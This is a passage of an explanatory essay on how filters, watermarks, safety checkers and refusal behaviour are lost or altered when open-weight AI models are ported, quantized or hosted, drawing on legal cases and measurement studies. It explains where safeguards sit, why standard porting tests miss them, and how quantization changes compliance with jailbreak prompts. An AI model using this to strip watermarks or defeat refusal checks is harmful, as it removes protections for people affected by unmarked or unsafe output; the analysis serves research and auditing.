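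Sun never relaxed its terms, and neither did Oracle after it bought Sun in 2010. Apache left the executive committee of Java's standards body that December and retired Harmony in 2011. Sun's terms kept Harmony from being certified but didn't stop Apache from writing and distributing the code. Google used parts of Harmony in Android, also without certification. Oracle later sued Google over patents and copyright, and in 2012 a jury found no patent infringement.

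The owner of a certification mark for AI models could refuse it to programs that lack a filter, which would give developers a reason to include one if their customers look for the mark. A programmer who doesn't care about the mark could ignore the requirement. The owner also couldn't easily make the mark compulsory by technical means. Sega's console displayed a message that Sega had produced or licensed a game whenever it found the letters S-E-G-A in the game's code. When the message appeared on Accolade's unlicensed games, Sega sued Accolade for trademark infringement. The Ninth Circuit held Sega primarily responsible for the false message because competitors knew of no other way to make their games run.

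The terms attached to a conformance test can also deter developers. Sun used its test suite to pursue a commercial aim as well as compatibility, and an independent developer who might have been happy to pass the tests refused the terms. A safeguard test would probably reach more ports if anyone could download and run it without signing anything.

### DVD players and DeCSS

The film industry had more success in getting independent manufacturers to accept protective rules. Studios encrypted films on DVD with a system called CSS, and a player needed secret keys to decrypt them. An industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, gave the keys only to companies that signed its licence. The licence required their players to restrict copying and to respect region codes, which limit where in the world a disc will play. Customers had no use for these rules, but manufacturers accepted them because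 a player without the keys could not show the films.

In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had written it with people he knew online, using information extracted from a licensed software player whose maker had failed to hide its key properly. DeCSS decrypted the films, but its creators had made no agreement with the association to enforce restrictions on regions or copying.

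The association first relied on trade secrets and sued people in California who had republished the program. That claim weakened as copies spread, and in 2004 an appeals court reversed a preliminary injunction because CSS was probably no longer secret.

Film studios were more successful with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools to do so. It applies to anyone who does either, whether or not they have signed a licence or copied any code. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, to stop posting DeCSS, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

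The law has an exception for reverse engineering to make programs work together. In *エミュレータ作成目的のリバース・エンジニアリングをフェアユースと判断* (March 2000), the Japanese software information centre SOFTIC took the exception and the Connectix ruling as signs that American policy on reverse engineering was settled. Five months later, the court in New York rejected the exception as a defence for Corley, who had not done any reverse engineering himself and was offering the program to everyone. Norwegian courts, by contrast, acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

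Section 1201 fits AI safeguards poorly. CSS controlled access to films, while an output filter usually controls what a model may produce and often protects no copyrighted work. Someone who writes new code for freely downloadable weights has no access control to circumvent. The section also does not generally require makers of electronics or computing products to respond to any particular technical measure, so a player that ignores a mark in a file is usually lawful unless its maker designed it to defeat an access control.

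The law is less clear for research on protected AI systems. GitHub's *Developer policy update* reports that a request to exempt security research on generative AI from section 1201 failed in the 2024 review, and that the next review is due in 2027.

Congress made one exception to its rule against requiring devices to respond to copy protection, and it is the most useful precedent for safeguards. Since 2000, section 1201(k) has required new VHS recorders sold in the United States to respond to a specified copy-protection signal. This duty applies even to a manufacturer that designed its recorder from scratch instead of licensing a design. A legislature can write a similar rule for AI filters or watermarks, and some AI statutes now impose similar duties on certain companies.

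### Code written by AI

When an AI system rewrites the code, whether anyone owns copyright in the new code is a separate question from whether the new code infringes copyright in the old code.

The US Copyright Office took the position in 1965 that a work needs a human author, and confirmed it in a January 2025 report. Most EU member states took a similar view in a 2024 questionnaire, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's overview *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). Under this approach, code that a model wrote entirely by itself has no copyright, but code with a significant human creative contribution may have some. The United Kingdom and Ireland differ in having special rules for computer-generated works.

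FSFE points out that nobody has the right to attach licence terms to public-domain software. If a developer had an AI system write its reference code, including the filter, the developer might be unable to use copyright to require others to keep the filter on, even if they copied the code word for word. Meeker thinks Blanchard moved chardet to a licence without a notice requirement partly to avoid the question of whether anyone owned the AI-written version.

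The main recent ruling related to infringement is *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, which the Ninth Circuit issued on 16 September 2026. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding assistant Copilot, trained on public code, sometimes reproduced their work almost verbatim without their names or licence terms. They relied on section 1202(b) of the DMCA, which prohibits removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice.

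The Ninth Circuit found that the programmers had standing to sue but upheld the dismissal of their claim. By their own account, Copilot created new works that had never contained the information, so it had not removed the information from an existing copy. The programmers had forfeited a second theory, about what happened to the notices on the input side, so the court did not consider it. Two claims for breach of contract remain in the case.

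The trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting GitHub, welcomed the decision, but its *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that AI-generated code can still infringe copyright and that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The programmers had no ordinary copyright infringement claim left in the case, so the ruling doesn't settle whether near-verbatim output infringes.

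The court's reasoning probably extends to watermarks, although the case was not about them. If a port never adds a watermark to its pictures, there is no mark to remove. Someone who strips the mark from an existing picture would be in a weaker legal position, at least if the picture is copyrighted and the mark identifies the copyright owner.

The most important open question for AI-assisted rewrites is whether code counts as independently written if the model that wrote it had trained on the original. To prove infringement, an author ordinarily has to show copying, usually through access to the work and similarity to it. Training would make access easy to prove. A court might then look only at how similar the two programs are, which would favour a rewrite with a new design, or it might be more suspicious of small similarities than it would be with a human programmer. No court has decided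 this. Even if a court found that such a rewrite infringed, the original author would get a remedy for the copied parts but not for the missing filter.

### The answer for each tool

| Legal tool | Does it bind someone who copied nothing and signed nothing? | What it can do for a safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | No | Gives the owner control over copies and modified versions of the code |
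| Licence condition | No | Makes it infringement to copy or modify the code without the safeguard, if the condition concerns one of the owner's exclusive rights |
| Contract | No | Holds the people who agreed to it to their promises |
| Trade secret | No, if the programmer got the information lawfully | Lets the owner trade secret keys for promises while they stay secret |
| Patent | Yes, if the new program uses the invention | Lets the owner demand a safeguard in return for a patent licence, but doesn't by itself prohibit leaving one out |
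| Certification mark | No, unless the programmer wants to use the mark | Rewards programs that pass a test |
| Anti-circumvention law | Yes, for bypassing access controls or supplying tools to do so | Protects locks on copyrighted works, but seldom requires anyone to build a safeguard |
| Other statutes | Yes, if the legislature covers that person or product | Can require the safeguard directly, whoever wrote the code |

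## How filters and watermarks disappear when a model is ported

Someone who ports a model without copying the developer's code is usually free to leave out its filter and watermark. Whether they do depends on how they approach the port, and the checks programmers normally run don't test for either safeguard.

### The steps of a port

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, maintains Transformers, a popular library for running them. The company's guide *Legacy model contribution* explains how to add a model to the library. Hugging Face now suggests trying a more modular method first, but the guide still describes every step in detail.

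The programmer first runs the developer's own code, loading the weights and tracing one forward pass (one run of numbers through the network) to see which parts of the code it uses. The guide says of these parts, "These are probably the only classes and functions you'll have to implement." In the formula y = post(f_W(pre(x))), the forward pass is f_W. An output filter is part of post, so it is never on the programmer's list of code to implement.

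The programmer then rebuilds the network in the library's own style and converts the weights file, copying the weights into the matching layers. Following the guide, they print any weights the new network didn't use, because leftovers suggest a mistake in the conversion. This could reveal a forgotten safeguard, but only one with weights in the same file, and no step lists the original code that wasn't ported.

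After that comes the comparison with the original, which Hugging Face considers the hardest part. The programmer gives both versions the same short list of token numbers, t, and turns off anything random. If f′ is the new implementation, each number in its output should satisfy

|f′_W(t) − f_W(t)| ≤ 0.001

If some outputs don't match, the programmer compares the two versions layer by layer, starting from the input, until they find where the results diverge. The guide recommends leaving text preparation out of this test and finding a function that runs a single forward pass. This is sensible for debugging because less can go wrong, but it also leaves preprocessing and postprocessing untested.

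Finally, the programmer adds the tokenizer, tests and documentation, and uploads the converted weights. Both versions of the tokenizer must turn the same sentence into the same numbers, but there is no such comparison for the code that handles finished outputs. The guide does ask for separate tests of any feature unique to the model, though it says people often overlook them. A contributor who considered a filter one of the model's features could include it in those tests.

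The routine for llama.cpp, an engine for running language models on ordinary computers, is similar, and none of its steps concerns a filter. In llama.cpp's *Model Conversion Example*, the programmer runs the original model, converts it to the project's file format, runs the converted version and compares the logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. One of the project's scripts rates a normalized error below 0.1 as an acceptable match. The programmer can then quantize the model (store its weights less precisely to save memory), check that it still predicts text well, and upload it.

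### How the comparison treats filters and watermarks

A port without the filter passes this comparison because the comparison ends before the filter would run. Comparing finished outputs wouldn't help much because, as with the BIOS, the tests rarely include anything that the filter would block. If a filter blocks one in a thousand ordinary outputs, twenty test outputs have about a 2% chance of revealing that it is missing.

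A watermark causes the opposite problem because it changes every output. The original program saves v + w, where v is the network's output picture and w is the faint pattern the program adds. A port that reproduces the network perfectly but omits the watermark saves v, so a strict comparison reports an error even though the network is correct. The programmer can fix this by adding the same watermark to the port, or by comparing the pictures before the original adds its mark. The second fix is less work, and a programmer who follows the advice to test the forward pass alone will be doing it already. The port then passes, and no later test will show that the watermark is missing.

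Watermarks for text work differently. Raschka (2026) explains the method in a set of slides. The program around a language model normally uses a random number to pick each token. A watermarking program doesn't draw that number freely. It computes the number from a secret key and the preceding tokens:

r = g(key, preceding tokens)

The text still reads naturally, since every token is one the model might have produced anyway. Someone with the key can later score how well a text fits the numbers the key would have generated, and a score above some threshold counts as a watermark. The watermark doesn't change the logits, so a port that picks tokens in the ordinary way would match the original's logits perfectly.

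According to Raschka, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark the text Claude writes. Claude's weights aren't public, so nobody outside the company can port the model and drop the watermark. If a developer put the same method in the reference code of an open-weight model, others could port the model without it.

### Stable Diffusion's checker and watermark

Stability AI and its academic partners released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. The reference code included a script that turns a text prompt into pictures. Juno360219 later posted a copy of this script on Hugging Face, in *replace*, which shows where the safeguards were.

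The network works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The script passes these pixels to a safety checker. If the checker flags a picture, the script replaces it with a stock image. The script then embeds the text "StableDiffusionV1" in the pixels as an invisible watermark and saves the file. If the user asked for several pictures, it also combines them into a grid, which it watermarks and saves.

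The checker is a small model that turns the picture into a list of numbers using CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. It flags the picture if these numbers are too close to those for certain unsafe concepts. The script downloads the checker's weights separately from the image generator's and gets the watermark encoder from an outside package. The main weights file therefore contains neither safeguard, and a port that loads this file and reproduces every step through the decoder is complete by the usual standard.

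#### Diffusers

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, already had the safety checker, and the reference script imports the checker's code from there. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for one variant of the model, lists the network, the decoder and a safety checker among the program's parts, but no watermarker.

In the same variant, the program returns a list of the pictures that the checker flagged, or None if the checker either flagged nothing or didn't run. An application that reads only this value can't tell a clean picture from an unchecked one. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a user trying to turn the checker on kept getting None from the corresponding field because their version of Diffusers was old. Someone who assumed that the checker was running would have had no reason to investigate.

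Diffusers did add a watermark for SDXL, the larger version of Stable Diffusion that Stability AI released in mid-2023. The watermark was a 48-bit message taken from Stability AI's demo code, and it depended on a separate package called invisible-watermark. At first, SDXL apparently could not run in Diffusers without this package. A student writing a master's thesis reported getting an error until they installed it. The Diffusers developers then released a patch that made the watermarker optional "under certain circumstances" to make SDXL easier to use.

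BOINC AI's *Stable Diffusion XL*, a copy of the Diffusers documentation, states the resulting rule. Unless the programmer decides otherwise, the program adds the watermark only if it finds the package. Hugging Face recommends installing the package so that other applications can recognise the pictures as synthetic. A missing package used to stop the program, but now it has no visible effect. Two people can therefore use the same weights and code, and one can produce watermarked pictures and the other unmarked ones without either having chosen to.

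Many users disliked the mark because they could see it. In *Visible red dots all over the image*, one user wrote that the dots were clear at normal viewing distance and looked more like a serious error than an invisible watermark. In *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, another generated the same picture of a burger with and without the mark and found stray pixels in the marked version. The master's student, who was making synthetic pictures to train a classifier, worried in the same thread that the pattern would distort the data. A port without the watermark produced visibly better pictures, whereas a PDF reader that ignores permission flags looks no different to most of its users. This gives programmers a reason to leave the mark out deliberately.

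Someone in that thread also tested whether pictures made with SDXL through Hugging Face's hosted service carried the mark. Nearly all the pictures they made with Diffusers on their own machine matched all 48 bits of the expected message. Most pictures from the hosted service matched about 21. Random bits would match 24 on average, so the detector found no watermark in them.

This could mean that the service never added the watermark, or that it added the watermark and then destroyed it by compressing its pictures before sending them. The same person had found that JPEG compression alone could cut the share of matching bits from 85% to 56%, which is also close to chance. Either way, the watermark would not help anyone trace a picture.

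#### InvokeAI and other programs

InvokeAI is an application for making pictures with Stable Diffusion. Its help page *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker* (2022, last updated in July 2023) describes both safeguards as user settings ("NSFW" means not safe for work).

InvokeAI's watermark is off by default. The team encourages users to turn it on if they plan to share images online, mainly because unmarked synthetic images could contaminate the training data of future models. The team also warns that the watermark makes files somewhat larger and that some users have reported worse image quality.

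The checker needs 1.2 GB of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 GB that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, so it won't run on cards with less than 6 GB. It also adds about a second per picture. It sometimes flags harmless pictures and often misses violent ones, so the team prefers not to call it a safety checker.

InvokeAI's developers knew about and considered both safeguards. Their page also describes two ways a safeguard can weaken even when a port includes it.

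The application can show a picture while it is still forming, but the checker runs only on the final result. A user who turns this display on briefly sees a coarse version of a picture before the checker blurs it. The reference script had no such display, so its checker didn't have to cover one. A new program can keep a filter and still add a feature that the filter doesn't cover.

InvokeAI's watermark also contains a different message. The reference script hides "StableDiffusionV1", which is 17 characters or 136 bits, whereas InvokeAI hides its own name, which is 64 bits. Diffusers uses a 48-bit message for SDXL. A detector needs the message's length and expected content, so one that looks for the original mark would not recognise a picture from InvokeAI as watermarked. Someone checking pictures needs a list of every program's message and has to add to it whenever a new port uses its own.

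Bumblebee, a library for the programming language Elixir, has its own version of the safety checker. The checker was probably easier to port than one might expect, because it is itself a network with published weights. A programmer can port it by the usual routine of loading, rebuilding and comparing, and the comparison will reveal any mistakes. This may partly explain why the checker seems to have reached more programs than the watermark. The watermark's red dots probably also discouraged programmers from including it.

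Hosting companies have also made the safeguards optional. Replicate's *Safety checking* explains that the company runs a checker for people who use SDXL and the Flux image models on its website, to protect them from unsafe images. Developers who use its API can skip the checker, for instance if they have their own. DeepInfra lists SDXL's watermark as a request setting. Most people probably leave such settings alone, so the host's default matters more than what the reference script did.

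### Sesame's speech model

The InvokeAI developers explained their choices, but it is harder to tell what the people who ported Sesame's text-to-speech model, CSM (Conversational Speech Model), were thinking. Sesame released the model on 13 March 2025 (*CSM 1B*, 2025).

In Sesame's reference code, the model produces a series of audio codes, a decoder turns them into sound, and the last step adds an inaudible watermark. In that step, a separate package resamples the sound to 44,100 samples per second and embeds five numbers that serve as a key. The program then returns the sound to its original rate. In a comment just above this step, Sesame's programmers explain what the watermark is for and ask other developers to keep it: "Please be a responsible AI citizen and keep the watermarking in place."

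The five numbers are in the published code, so anyone can detect or forge the mark. Sesame therefore asks people who use CSM in another application to choose their own key and keep it secret. Sesame's online demo has included the watermarking file since the release.

When developers copy code, they keep its safeguards by default, along with the parts they were supposed to change. At least one voice-cloning project copied Sesame's files outright, and its version still has the watermark, Sesame's public key, and the comment asking other developers to replace that key.

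Hugging Face's Transformers library has included a version of the speech model CSM since 2025. Its speech generation function cuts the audio codes off at the end marker, decodes them and returns the sound without adding a watermark (Hugging Face, 2025). The examples in the port's documentation, Hugging Face's *Csm*, also generate speech and save it to a file without a watermark step.

The port's programmers handled other differences carefully. For example, CSM doesn't support some of the usual rules for when to stop generating, and if a user sets one of these, the program displays a warning that it will ignore the rule. The function has no similar warning about the watermark, though adding one would have taken a line or two.

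The other rewrite, *CSM-1B-HF*, is by a single programmer, thomasgauthier, who describes it as "a complete rewrite of the pytorch code provided by Sesame" and thanks Claude and ChatGPT for help with the documentation and the code. The README's list of changes from Sesame's version mentions new classes and support for training but not the watermark. The example code doesn't include the watermark either, nor does the to-do list, which extends to reinforcement learning.

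Neither project gives a reason for omitting the watermark. The comment is at the end of the function that generates speech, so a programmer who read the whole function would have seen it, but one who traced only the forward pass would have stopped earlier, at the audio codes. The omission could also have been deliberate, for practical reasons. Keeping the watermark would have meant depending on another package, and a library would have needed a way for users to supply their own keys, because Sesame's was not meant for other people's applications. The library's developers may have considered watermarking a job for whoever builds the application. If so, application developers would need to know this, and the port's documentation doesn't include it.

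The uncertainty also affects people who never see any of this code. Featherless runs open models for paying customers. Featherless' *CSM-1B*, a page last edited on 27 August 2026, more than 17 months after the release, mentions Sesame's watermark but says the company would still have to test its output to find out whether the mark is there. The same page lists in detail which request fields have no effect, so Featherless was hardly careless about documentation. It had not checked for the watermark, and its customers' applications would work with or without it.

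Sesame's key is public, so Featherless or one of its customers could generate clips and run Sesame's detector on them. Finding the mark would be good evidence that the watermark had survived. If the detector found nothing, the watermark could be missing, Featherless could be using a private key, or converting the audio to another format could have damaged the mark.

### Guard models and visible reasoning

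The reference code for a language model often has no output filter, so porting the model removes fewer safeguards. The developer may instead recommend a safeguard and leave others to add it.

Meta advises developers to deploy its Llama models only as part of a larger system with additional safeguards. It publishes one such safeguard, Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. To use it, a developer has to download this second model, run it on every exchange and write code to handle whatever it classifies as unsafe.

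Like Stable Diffusion's checker, a guard model is a network with its own weights, so a programmer can convert it for llama.cpp like any other language model. But the llama.cpp routine converts one model at a time, and nothing in it connects the guard to the model it checks. A guard model also needs more memory than an image checker. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, as many as the smallest Llama 3.1 model, so running both together on a laptop takes roughly twice the memory of running that Llama model alone.

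The original Llama download does not include a guard model, so a port without one has not removed it. But a port can lose Meta's recommendation to use one. The llama.cpp scripts create a new Hugging Face page for the converted model, and many people who run the model will only look at that page. The person who uploads the model decides whether the page includes Meta's recommendation.

OpenAI's advice not to show users the reasoning of gpt-oss is easier to follow because it requires only code that separates the reasoning from the answer, not a second model. Comparing logits doesn't test that code, so a port could match the original on every logit and still show users the reasoning.

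In 2025, Ollama's command-line program for running models locally displayed the model's reasoning by default, with labels marking its start and end and an option to hide it. This doesn't clearly conflict with OpenAI's advice, which concerns what developers show the users of their products. Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer is usually both developer and user, and may well want to see how the model reached its answer. The risk is that a developer builds a product for other people on top of such a program and shows them whatever it prints, including the reasoning.

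### Measuring how many image generators mark their output

The cases so far are individual programs, and people tend to write about the ones that lost a filter or watermark. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, measured how common marking was across 50 widely used image generators.

They picked most of the systems from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. On Hugging Face, they took five popular demo applications (called Spaces) and the five most downloaded image models whose pages had a widget where visitors can try the model. They made at least two pictures with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the system refused to depict Trump.

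They then looked for machine-readable marks, including invisible watermarks and notes in the file's metadata. They read each system's documentation and, where possible, its code, and ran the detection tools they could find on all the pictures.

| Kind of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark | Of these, only on some pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end products, whose company also developed the model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
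| Applications that use other companies' models through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Widgets and Spaces on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Own-brand applications that don't disclose their model | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 5 |

38% of the systems marked at least some of their pictures, and 28% marked all the ones the researchers checked. Companies that ran their own models usually marked their pictures, but few others did. The two Hugging Face systems that marked pictures were both Spaces. None of the five widgets did, although they ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL and two versions of Flux.

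The study's best comparison is between these widgets and DreamStudio, Stability AI's own product, which also ran Stable Diffusion models and whose pictures had an invisible watermark. The developer and model family were the same, but the code around the weights differed. The model versions may also have differed, and compression could have hidden a watermark in the widgets' pictures, as it could have in the SDXL test on Hugging Face's hosted service.

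The differences between the rows are weaker evidence that marks get lost when a model passes from one company to another, because large companies have their own reasons for marking pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that many of them also run social networks or search engines and don't want to fill these, or their own training data, with unlabelled synthetic pictures. Makers of small apps don't have this worry, and some of their customers would rather have pictures that nobody can identify as AI-generated. These apps might mark few pictures even if every model came with a watermark that was easy to keep.

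Three of the six API-based applications that marked their pictures, Bing, Canva and the French chatbot Le Chat, had added their own marks, so they aren't examples of surviving marks either. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that these marks either differed from those of the model's developer or gave no sign that another company's model was involved.

Six systems outside the end-to-end group, including the other three API-based applications, had an invisible watermark that their documentation didn't mention. The researchers detected it with the open-source package that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, use in some of their code. The systems' developers most likely ran code that already contained the watermark and never noticed, which would mean that a watermark can be kept, as well as lost, by accident. Five of the six systems marked only some of their images, perhaps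 because they offered several models and only some of these came with the watermark.

Most of the marks the researchers did find were fragile. Twelve systems used metadata, which social networks often strip from pictures automatically, and six of these had no other kind of mark. Only eight systems had an invisible watermark.

Visible labels were rarer still. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that four systems (8%) always put a visible mark on the picture. Another five did so only in the free version or if the user wanted it, bringing the total to nine (18%). In several small apps, the mark mainly served to sell subscriptions, because paying customers could remove it.

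The true number of marked systems may be somewhat higher than 19. The researchers would have missed any watermark that a company neither documents nor offers a detector for. Some systems had no download button, so the researchers saved those pictures in other ways, which may have removed metadata. They also tested the systems before the EU's marking rules applied, and companies may have changed their practice since.

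Rijsbosch and colleagues would like model developers to build robust watermarks into image generation itself, so that other companies would have to actively remove a mark instead of having to add one. One method they mention hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. A developer of Diffusers had suggested this method, called tree-ring watermarking, as a replacement for the mark that caused the red dots, and it might well have solved that problem. But the inference code generates the starting noise, so a port that generates its own noise would lose this watermark too, though it would keep one that the developer had trained into the weights.

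## How a model's behaviour changes when new code runs the same weights

Moving a model to new code keeps the refusal training in its weights, but the model may refuse more or less often than it did under the original code. The weights only turn a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next token. New code can feed them a slightly different sequence, use a different method to pick a token from the probabilities, or store the weights less precisely. Researchers have measured unintended changes in some builds that refuse fewer harmful requests than the original, and in others that refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Developers and hosting companies have begun to compare implementations, but mostly for accuracy.

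### Chat templates and system prompts

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where the system message, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. The model's chat template, such as OpenAI's harmony format, defines this layout. In refusal training, the model learns to decline requests that arrive in this layout.

If a port leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message. A port can also use the right template but tokenize it wrongly. If it treats a marker as ordinary text, it will split what should be a single reserved token into several pieces that the model has never seen in that role. A programmer will notice the garbled replies that big mistakes produce, but small mistakes, such as a repeated start marker, may leave ordinary answers looking fine.

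Even a correct template can produce different inputs. Llama 3.2's template includes a date, which Kaya (2026) held fixed in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* to keep test runs comparable.

There is limited evidence on how templates affect refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested small models trained to imitate larger ones. This training made them less safe in every input format tested, but by different amounts, so a refusal rate measured in one format may not hold in another. The best-documented template problem concerns accuracy. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer investigated why the model Kimi K2 handled tool calls (structured requests to run a search or other program) worse on vLLM than on its developer's own service. The engineer recommended using copies of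 the model with updated chat templates.

A port can also drop or replace the default system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They distinguished between a model becoming better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and a model becoming more willing to refuse any request. System prompts mostly changed how willing models were to refuse. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusing unsafe requests than under prompts that prioritised answering.

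The difference is moderate. A model with this study's typical ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. A port that loses a cautious default prompt would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds. The results for the three proprietary models are less certain, since each was tested on only 28 to 30 of the requests used for this analysis.

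### Sampling settings

The program around the model turns its logits into a choice of token. If l_i is the logit of token i, the program picks that token with probability

P(i) = exp(l_i / T) / Σ_j exp(l_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting in the code. Suppose a harmful request leaves the model with two possible first words, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Sure" with a logit of 0. At T = 1 the program picks "Sure" 12% of the time. At T = 0.5 this falls to 2%, and at T = 1.5 it rises to 21%. At T = 0 the program always takes the likeliest token, so it never picks "Sure".

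The example has only two words, but the first few tokens matter a lot in practice because they largely determine whether current models refuse. A port with a different default temperature can therefore refuse at a different rate even if its logits exactly match those of the reference code.

Random choice also makes single answers unreliable as evidence. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) varied the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices) for four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 6.7% to 12.0% of the prompts had highly unstable results. If a port answers one harmful request, that is little evidence that it behaves differently from the original, which might have answered the same request on another run.

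### Quantization

People who run models on laptops and phones usually run quantized copies. A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of sixteen values, plus some scaling factors, and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the program computes f_{W+E} instead of f_W. So a quantized port doesn't run exactly the same weights, although most people would say it runs the same model.

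Kaya tested 4-bit copies of three small chat models against their 16-bit originals on the same prompts. Of 400 requests written to talk a model out of refusing, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Fifty-four of the prompts worked only on the original, and 13 worked only on the copy.

The copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The original went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

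To find out how much change to expect from trivial differences, Kaya also ran 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. In the test with supplied openings, the copies' verdicts differed from the originals' on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall rates stayed about the same.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise, moved the two affected models by several points in either direction but close to zero on average. The shifts therefore depended on the particular errors that rounding produced. This would explain why audits disagree, because two programs that both round to 4 bits make different errors.

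Common quality checks can miss such changes. Llama-3.2-3B with only half the rounding error predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, but complied 5.8 points less often. The usual llama.cpp check, which tests whether a quantized model still predicts text well, would probably not have caught this.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger changes across 51 combinations of model and storage format, built from six models. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values. The 68-point fall was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B. The changes were smaller when measured by an AI judge, but one GPTQ copy still changed by 51 points.

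The two studies conflict on one model. The refusal rate fell 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B but did not shift in Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model. The studies used different prompts and perhaps different software to make the copies. They agree more closely on Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format from llama.cpp. Kaya found no significant shift with it in either of the two models tested, and Kadadekar's judge recorded no change above 2.7 points in any of six models. Both studies conclude that each copy needs its own safety test.

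Averages over several models can also hide these shifts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often models refused 250 harmless prompts. The average refusal rate barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A program can also store the KV cache at lower precision without changing the weights file. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the program doesn't have to recompute them, and some engines compress it to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 320 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of them with an uncompressed cache, 65.0% at 4 bits, 76.6% at 3 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits.

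Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only slightly at 4 bits, from 35.6% (114 requests) to 33.4% (107). But the 4-bit version complied with 23 of the 114 requests the original had refused, so it must have refused about 16 others that the original had not. Comparing only the totals would miss most of these changes. Kaya's 8-bit copies show, though, that some switching is normal even when nothing important has changed.

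### Differences between hosts

Companies that host open-weight models make all these choices for their customers. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b by running a mathematics exam, AIME 2025, 32 times on each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts each had a median score of 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 questions. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models, 36.7%.

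Azure scored lower because its older version of vLLM ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium instead of high. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure also scored 93.3%, while Amazon scored 80.0%.

These results measure only accuracy. The Azure fault could also have affected refusals, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety rules before it answers, but the exam contains no requests that a model should refuse. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of hosts in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* but did not measure refusals either. They found that hosts of the same open-weight models differed more in speed, maximum input length and error handling than in listed price.

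Durner reports on a personal blog that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security evaluations sometimes differed by 10 points or more between Hugging Face's Transformers running on a consumer graphics card and vLLM running on a data-centre chip. Because both the software and the hardware changed, the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

Some developers now publish tests for the services that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had received many complaints about poor benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these complaints to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 in its own API's thinking mode and released a verifier with six tests. The first checks that a host enforces the right settings. The others cover reading text in images, understanding images, mathematics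 with long answers, tool calls and programming, but none of the six covers refusals.

The tool-call test replays a fixed set of prompts on a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. In results from 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 tool calls for the official service and 1,703 for the host Fireworks, which is 13% fewer. All of Fireworks' calls were in the correct format, so a check of the format alone would have missed the difference. Whether a model refuses a request is similar to whether it calls a tool, and the same method could measure changes in refusals.

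### Whisper's checks for invented text

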